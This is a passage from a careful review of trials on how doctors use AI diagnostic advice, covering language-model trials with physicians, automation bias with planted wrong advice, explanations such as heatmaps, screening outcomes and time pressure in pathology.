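The differences are small. A radiologist who was one standard deviation better on the confidence measure gained about half a point more. The pattern also weakens in some subgroups, including a sample of 140 that Martin built to resemble the earlier one, where neither association was statistically significant. Radiologists' calibration was measured but not experimentally changed, so the result does not show that training them to judge their own accuracy would make AI advice more useful.

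### GPT-4 and fifty physicians

CheXpert gives numbers for a fixed list of findings, but a doctor can describe a whole case to a language model chatbot and argue with its answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested chatbot advice with 50 American physicians in November and December 2023. Half could use GPT-4, through OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, along with their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual references.

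Each physician had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group each physician was in.

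The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. As Sánchez points out, this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points better than physicians working without it. That estimate is much less certain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points, because it comes from only three runs through the six cases.

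The trial did not measure whether the physicians rejected good advice. A researcher entered each case into GPT-4 with a prompt that the team had refined over several attempts, while the physicians had no training and wrote their own prompts. More than a quarter of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once. Some may therefore have received worse advice than the researchers did, while others may have rejected good advice.

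The result is also dated, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times and more doctors now use language models at work. It is still important because it showed that doctors who are given an AI that diagnoses better than they do may still perform far worse than the AI alone.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close that gap, using the same kind of cases and the same scoring. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised to act as a colleague. One group pasted the whole case into the AI and saw its analysis before answering. The other answered first, using conventional references, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment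 on any differences.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI's advice came before their own assessment and 82% when it came after, compared with 75% using conventional references. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the summary. Neither group of physicians with AI advice differed significantly from the AI alone.

However, the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, not from a separate control group, so part of their improvement to 82% could have come from having a second look at the case. The AI's opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. They had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis.

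*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a study of chest pain, has a more serious problem with the second look because it had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI advice. Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient, answered four questions, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when a white man played the patient, and from 63% to 80% when a Black woman did. The researchers assigned the videos at random, but every physician received the advice. The paper doesn't report GPT-4's accuracy on its own.

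GPT-4 also had an advantage in that study, because it received a written description naming a subtle abnormality that the physicians had to spot on a heart tracing. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. The study shows that physicians will change important decisions on an AI's advice. Much of the improvement came from the question about where to send the patient, which only 12% of physicians initially answered correctly.

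Doctors also made better treatment decisions with AI advice in a trial with a proper control group. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases. Half used GPT-4 and conventional references, and the other half used only conventional references. Goh and colleagues report in their chest-pain paper that the physicians with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the others, but no higher than GPT-4 alone.

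*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5. It tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, on up to ten complex cases each. Of these, 44 were assigned to work without AI, and 53 to answer first, read a suggestion the model had produced in advance, and then answer again. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

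Doctors without AI were right in 37.2% of cases, and doctors with it were right in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1%. In 178 cases, the doctor's first diagnosis was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but doctors corrected their diagnosis in only 85. Unlike in the 2024 trial, the correct answer was on the doctor's screen in all of these cases, so poor prompting cannot explain the 93 uncorrected errors. The doctors relied on GPT-5 too little, although they could not be certain which of its suggestions were right.

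Before seeing any advice, the AI group was right only 25.4% of the time, a surprising 12 points below the group without AI. People who expect help may put less work into a first answer, though the trial did not test this. The AI group's accuracy rose 32 points after the advice, but ended only 20 points above that of the group without AI. The 20-point difference is the better guide to what AI advice adds, because the 32-point gain is measured from the AI group's low first score.

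*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors in conditions closer to a real appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. In about half of them, an assistant from Medsys AI listened and suggested diagnoses and questions during the conversation. The assistant used GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and a library of medical guidelines.

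The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The estimated gain is 12.3 points, with a wide interval from 2.7 to 22.6. Their first choice was right 57% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker, but the graders did not know which consultations had used it, and the researchers published their data.

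Researchers could not test this AI entirely on its own, because its only information from the patient came through the doctor's questions. In the trials with written cases, someone had already asked the right questions and written down the answers.

### Why the gains differ

If a trial also tested the AI alone, we can calculate how much of the gap between the unaided doctors and the AI closed when doctors received its advice.

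| Trial and AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | about 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about 51% |

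These shares are rough. If we use the 90% score for the AI alone that Everett and colleagues give in their summary, the shares for their trial fall to 47% and 67%.

The 2024 and 2025 trials both used forms of GPT-4, and GPT-4 working alone scored no higher in 2025, so a better model does not explain the difference in results. The doctors did use it differently, though. In 2024 they could ask GPT-4 anything or nothing about a case. In 2025 they had to give it the full case, and it replied with ranked diagnoses and next steps, the same kinds of answers the graders scored. The doctors in the 2025 trial may also have had more experience with AI. In the 2024 trial, 16% used language models every week, while in the 2025 trial at least a third of each group described themselves as frequent users of generative AI.

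How the AI presents its answer may also matter. In a 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a language model's standard answer were 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both intervals ran from a small loss to a gain of around 10 points, so the experiment does not settle which format is better.

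Part of the difference between trials comes from what the doctors without AI were allowed to use. The physicians in the 2024 trial could look things up, so that trial measured what GPT-4 added beyond that. The Spanish doctors had no outside help when they worked without the assistant, and Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that the lack of other resources in their own control group contributed to the gain. These doctors might have got some of the same help from a textbook or a search engine.

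Harder cases leave more room for improvement. Specialists and other doctors working alone usually missed the diagnosis in the kidney cases, and Cusacovich and colleagues chose cases that doctors are likely to get wrong. A gain of 12 or 20 points on such cases does not mean a similar gain across a normal day's patients, most of whom may have conditions that the doctor would recognise without the advice.

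Training may also affect how much doctors gain from AI advice. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a trial by Qazi and others in Pakistan, where doctors who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, while doctors without the model scored 42.6%. The adjusted gain of 27.5 points is the largest of any trial here. But the doctors, cases and setting all differed from those in the American trials, so comparing the trials cannot show how much of the gain came from the course.

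### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The shortfall appeared in tasks where people made decisions, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a fake review. Results were significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. People working with AI also tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI is now often better than doctors at diagnosis, at least on written cases. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved language models.

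A more recent review covers language models in medicine, but it mainly compares them with doctors. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, the review covered 4,609 studies, and only 19 of those that used real-world data were randomised trials. The models outperformed people in a third of the direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. An AI that outperforms doctors on tidy written cases may therefore have a smaller lead, or none, with real patients.

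### From fewer errors to healthier patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested AI advice in real appointments at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI carried out the study with Penda, and its model GPT-4o powered the software. During a visit, the software checked the clinician's notes in the background and flagged possible mistakes. The clinician could then change the plan or carry on.

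In the study, researchers compared clinicians with and without the system across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the system. These are relative reductions of roughly one error in seven. The researchers did not test the AI without a clinician.

The reviewers judged the visits from the written records, and the software also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect better records of the same care. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards.

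The errors may still have harmed patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so the benefit of preventing errors is hard to detect. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients receive the wrong treatment and AI advice prevents 13% of those mistakes, or 1.3 per 100 patients. If one wrong treatment in ten stops a patient from recovering, the advice helps about one extra patient in 770 to recover. If 4% of patients would otherwise fail to recover, a trial would need about 350,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could detect the benefit only if the patients were sicker or the errors that the AI prevented were unusually dangerous.

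A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can kill if doctors miss it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a hospital system that gradually introduced an AI to look for these clots, using data on more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it reported none.

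Patient mortality did not change. The number of scans rose by 16% over the period and each radiologist read nearly twice as many per month, while the speed of diagnosis stayed about the same. The researchers suggest the AI helped the hospitals handle more work without harming patients. But the hospitals did not assign the AI to patients at random, and changes in staffing or the mix of patients could have hidden a benefit or a harm.

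The radiologists also accepted the AI's advice more often over time. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and by the second year 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started to check it less carefully. The rate of agreement is not enough to tell which, because it does not show whether the radiologists or the AI were right when they disagreed.

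## What do clinicians do when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, though experienced clinicians do so less often. In experiments that measured this, doctors adopted wrong suggestions between about one-sixth and four-fifths of the time, depending on the doctor and on how the AI presented its answer. Doctors also reject a good deal of correct advice.

### Why researchers plant errors

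A doctor's average score with AI advice is a poor measure of whether she can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. One doctor accepts all its advice and gets 90 right. Another accepts the right advice in 84 of the 90 cases and corrects the AI in 6 of the other 10, so she also gets 90. If a new scanner then cuts the AI's accuracy to 70%, and both doctors keep accepting right advice and correcting wrong advice at the same rates, the first gets 70 right and the second about 83.

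To study how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers need enough examples of it. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only about two mistakes in 40 cases, so researchers alter some of the advice or make it up. This also lets them choose which cases get wrong advice, which is useful because an AI's own mistakes tend to come on hard cases that people might get wrong without it.

Even when researchers plant errors in the AI's advice, a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may not have got it from the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in radiology, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Some of those doctors might have made the same mistake alone, and only a comparison with unaided answers can show how many.

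### Two experiments from 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The system showed a coloured heatmap over the image, which the radiologists could switch off. It suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

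| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard to read.

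In the middle column, radiologists at every level also rejected about one right suggestion in five. The inexperienced group rejected 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones, which gives little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They may have noticed more errors than they corrected, because after rejecting a wrong category they still had to pick the right one from those left. Over the 40 mammograms, these rates work out at about 62% correct for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

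The other experiment did include cases without AI advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians saw the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

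The clinicians saw two cases without AI advice and six with it. In three of the six, the advice came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three it came from a model the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

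The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI advice. When the advice came without heatmaps, the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. A bias like this one also does more harm than the average shows, because the errors fall on the same group of patients every time.

### How far experience protects

More recent experiments also find that experienced readers resist wrong advice better. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms between March and June 2024. The radiologists read them first without AI, then with an AI's ratings, then with the ratings and heatmaps, in sessions at least a month apart. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers secretly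 shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, an error small enough to be plausible.

When the radiologists saw a wrong AI rating before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they judged first, they switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. Judging first therefore seems to have protected them very little, although the 36.1% may include some errors they would have made without the AI. When the AI's rating came first, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong ratings and the most experienced followed 30.0%.

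In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the AI's false alarms affected inexperienced readers most. Nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

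Each experiment had only two, three or five very experienced readers, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The results also differ on whether experience protects readers from wrong advice. The experts in the aneurysm study ignored the false alarms, but the very experienced readers in the 2023 mammography experiment still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. Those readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

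Novices may defer to the AI because they have little confidence in their own judgement. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. A radiologist who believes those ratings is sensible to follow the AI, but the ratings are mistaken, and the AI's ten correct suggestions at the start of the study encouraged the mistake.

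### When the AI misses a cancer

Most planted errors are wrong statements, but an AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study, published in July 2026, that used real mistakes by a commercial AI. Ten readers examined mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI outlines suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms.

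On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the AI. On the false alarms, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

One of the normal mammograms suggests why. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they read it without the AI. Only two did when they read it with the AI, which outlined three regions but scored none of them above 35. A low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had already worried them. So an outline that researchers count as a false alarm can still give the reader useful information.

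Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the missed cancers, readers fixed on points in the image slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But a 6% drop in fixations looks small beside a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't outlined it.

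### Trained physicians and a chatbot

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias in 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use their usual references and choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

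*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study in which half of the physicians received AI recommendations with serious errors inserted into three of the six. These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

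The course did not fully protect the physicians from the AI's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without the AI, so the result does not show that advice with errors in half the cases is worse than no advice.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help a clinician catch an error if checking it takes less work than doing the task again. Suppose an AI flags a dose as too high because the patient's kidney function has fallen. The doctor can check the kidney function in seconds by opening the laboratory result. If the AI labels a lung abnormal and colours it yellow, the doctor still has to read the image.

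A radiologist can check an AI's outline on an image by looking at the outlined spot, but to check that the AI missed nothing, she has to search the whole image, as she would without the AI. This may partly explain why the Nottingham readers coped with false alarms but not with missed cancers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

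American regulators have asked developers to make an AI's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. The Michigan experiment tested one form of transparency, heatmaps showing the parts of the X-ray that the model had used most. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The estimated benefit, 2.3 points after rounding, was not statistically significant, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have recovered less than two-thirds of the loss.

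Checking should have been easy in at least one of those cases. The heatmap for the model that relied on age highlighted the patient's bones, not the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To catch the error, they had to know that the heatmap showed what the model had relied on, and then recognise that it should not have relied on bones.

In the Milan experiment, by contrast, heatmaps cut the share of wrong ratings that radiologists followed from 36.1% to 17.8% when the advice came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The radiologists were breast specialists who read mammograms every day, which may have made the heatmaps easier to use. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the heatmaps came in the last session, when the radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time. The adjusted analysis also found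 a smaller benefit, with the odds of following a wrong rating 44% lower with heatmaps, compared with about 62% lower in the raw counts.

The way the researchers planted the errors may also have helped clinicians notice them. If the researchers shifted only the rating and left the heatmap as it was, the heatmap still showed the evidence for the AI's original rating, and the mismatch could have revealed the error. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap will usually match the wrong rating.

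Heatmaps added little in another experiment. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, ranks this experiment among the more reliable. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for being understandable and trustworthy. Clinicians may therefore like explanations that do little to improve their accuracy.

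A language model's answer can come with a written explanation, which gives a doctor more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI, a much larger gain than with a plain answer or a list of possible diagnoses. The ranges below cover both cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

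| What the radiologists saw | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was right | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses (following means choosing the first) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The researchers argue that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but the figures fit that explanation only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Naming five options may make a doctor less likely to think of a sixth, as the researchers suggest. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the plain answer. They followed right diagnoses more often, but they also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not.

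The reasoning made no significant difference in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this comparison left out the cases where the format had changed the advice. The radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty.

### Right advice that doctors reject

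Doctors who reject correct advice and keep a wrong diagnosis, as those in the French kidney trial often did, can harm patients as much as doctors who adopt a wrong suggestion. Experiments that report only how often people follow wrong advice do not measure this error.

In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues measured both errors in four medical studies, which covered 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, including some on MRI scans, X-rays and heart tracings. The clinicians and the AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but this doesn't show that the AI influenced them, because a clinician might have given the same answer without it. The researchers therefore compared each clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the clinician's final answer.

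One measure, self-anchoring, covers cases where a clinician starts out wrong and the AI is right. It divides the odds that she keeps her wrong answer by the odds that the advice corrects it, so a value of 1 means the two are equally common. The value for the MRI decisions was 6.94, which means that clinicians in these cases usually kept their wrong answers despite correct advice.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed some of their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons split fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

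A resident who changes her rating just because she trusts the AI will be right only as often as the AI is, but if the AI shows her a lump she missed, she can look at it and judge for herself.

### From planted errors to real patients

Whether following an AI does harm overall depends on how often it is wrong. In the Michigan experiment, advice without heatmaps raised accuracy by 2.9 points when it came from the ordinary model and lowered it by 11.3 when it came from a biased one. If clinicians reacted the same way to any mix of the two, the advice would help on average as long as fewer than about one case in five came from a biased model. The experiments used much higher rates. Both planted-error studies in mammography made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and the Michigan and Pakistani researchers tampered with half of the advice. AuntMinnieEurope notes that a 30% error rate is far above what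 a hospital's system would produce.

People may react differently when errors are rare, however. In the Nottingham test set, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of 60 cases. If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist would encounter a cancer the AI had missed about once in 1,700 examinations. Frequent mistakes may make participants in an experiment more cautious, while a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row has little to keep her alert. If so, the experiments understate how often doctors follow wrong advice when they receive it.

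The share of patients who are ill also matters. Half of the mammograms in Milan showed cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) points out that radiologists reading a list with more cancers than usual may unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious. Real errors also differ in kind from planted ones. A planted error can fall on an easy image, where a doctor has a good chance of catching it. If a real AI tends to fail on the images that people also find difficult, doctors will catch fewer of its errors.

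No patient depends on the answer in a simulated case, so participants may follow the AI more or less often than they would at work. There, they might check its advice more carefully because a mistake could hurt someone, or less carefully because the waiting list is long. The radiologists who read GPT-4's explanations had no time limit.

Evidence from real screening is more reassuring. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the others found 5.0. If the AI-supported readers had also been missing many tumours because the AI hadn't flagged them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and in the trial's analysis AI-supported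 reading was no worse on this measure.

MASAI measured the combined effect of the AI's good and bad advice, so it does not show how often radiologists followed wrong advice. Its result also holds only for an AI that stays as accurate as the one in the trial. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine. Hall reports that Clauser thinks the most reliable remedy is for each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

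## How does time pressure change the use of AI advice?

In most experiments that vary the time available, people with less time follow AI advice more closely if they see it before forming their own view. If they have already given an answer, having less time to reconsider usually makes them keep it. Either response can be sensible, because people in a hurry are also less accurate without advice.

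### What a deadline takes away

To judge whether AI advice is right, a person has to read it and compare it with the evidence. If she runs out of time, she still has to choose, and the answers she already has are the AI's and her own first impression.

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often start from a figure in front of them, called an anchor, and adjust away from it, usually not far enough. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues treat AI advice as an anchor. They draw on a model in which people rationally stop adjusting early, giving up some accuracy to save time. In this model, the more valuable each second is, the sooner a person stops and the closer her answer stays to the AI's advice. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) adds that demanding conditions leave people with fewer mental resources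 for deciding whether to rely on a system, so they are more likely to decide by intuition.

The earlier example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time shows how a deadline can lower accuracy. They disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the AI is right in 18 of those. Suppose that when she has enough time, the person overrides the AI in 60% of the disagreements where it is wrong and 15% of those where it is right. She then corrects 4.8 of the AI's errors, adds 2.7 of her own and gets 92.1% right. If she has no time to check, her accuracy depends on what she does instead. The last column repeats the calculation for an AI that is right only 70% of the time.

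| What she does when they disagree | Cases right out of 100, AI 90% accurate | Cases right out of 100, AI 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, then overrides 60% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice | 92.1 | 82.3 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90 | 70 |
| Overrides half of the advice at random | 85 | 75 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 80 | 80 |

With the better AI, having no time to check lowers her accuracy by only 2.1 points if she accepts the advice, but by 12.1 points if she keeps her own first answer. With the worse AI, it lowers her accuracy by 12.3 points if she accepts the advice and by 2.3 points if she keeps her own answer. A milder deadline might leave her time to check half of the disagreements. With the better AI, she would then get about 91% right if she accepted the advice in the other half and 86% if she kept her own answers.

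These figures assume she is still right 80% of the time when she hurries. If haste cuts her accuracy to 70%, the 90% AI is right in 79% of their disagreements instead of 69%. Someone who knows she is hurrying therefore has a good reason to give the advice more weight, so a rise in reliance under time pressure is not enough to show automation bias. The more important test is whether she can still tell right advice from wrong.

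### Ten seconds to estimate tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists and 15 with more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown.

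Pathologists routinely estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample, usually by eye, because counting every cell would take too long. The estimate matters because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The AI was a working cell detector. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Besides its estimate, it showed an example of a cell it had classified as a tumour cell and one it had classified as healthy. The experts could also switch on coloured dots marking the cells it had counted.

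*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, explains how the researchers chose the ten-second countdown. They calculated that a person needs about seven seconds to enter an answer, then raised the limit to ten because people in a pilot test found seven too short. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed. The experts could still submit an answer after the ten seconds, so the countdown limited how long they could see the image clearly more than how long they could think.

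| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Mean error with AI, in percentage points | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those overturned answers | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown raised the mean error by 1.74 points when the experts worked alone and by 0.49 points when they had the AI. The difference between these increases was far from significant (p = 0.46), so it is at most weak evidence that the AI reduced the effect of time pressure. The rise without AI is also uncertain, because it was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which tests for a change only in the expected direction. The overall effect of time pressure across both rounds was not significant (p = 0.19). Because the AI round always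 came second, practice may also explain part of the improvement between rounds.

The researchers counted overturned answers using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer with wrong advice from the AI. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a right answer with correct advice. By this standard, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, even though the average error fell.

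The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. It does not measure how often experts followed wrong advice when they received it, so it is not directly comparable to the much higher rates in the mammography experiments.

The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. Their evidence for greater severity is that mean error among the overturned answers rose from 19.42 to 27.79 points. Each mean comes from only 19 answers, and they did not test the difference. The errors varied so widely that chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

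### How much of the change did the AI cause?

No group in this experiment repeated the task without AI, so we do not know how often the experts would have changed their answers anyway. An expert who estimates 22% tumour cells may well estimate 28% when she sees the same image two weeks later, which crosses the threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in 110 of the 560 assessments the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If 15% of right answers would cross the threshold on a second unaided attempt, about 16 of the 38 reversals would have happened without any advice. The true rate could be higher or lower, but people are most likely to cross the threshold by chance on images close to 25%, where an AI with a small error is also most likely to be on the wrong side. The 7% therefore probably overstates how often the AI's advice caused experts to abandon a right answer.

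The same problem affects the measure of reliance, which is a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = distance moved from the first estimate / (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

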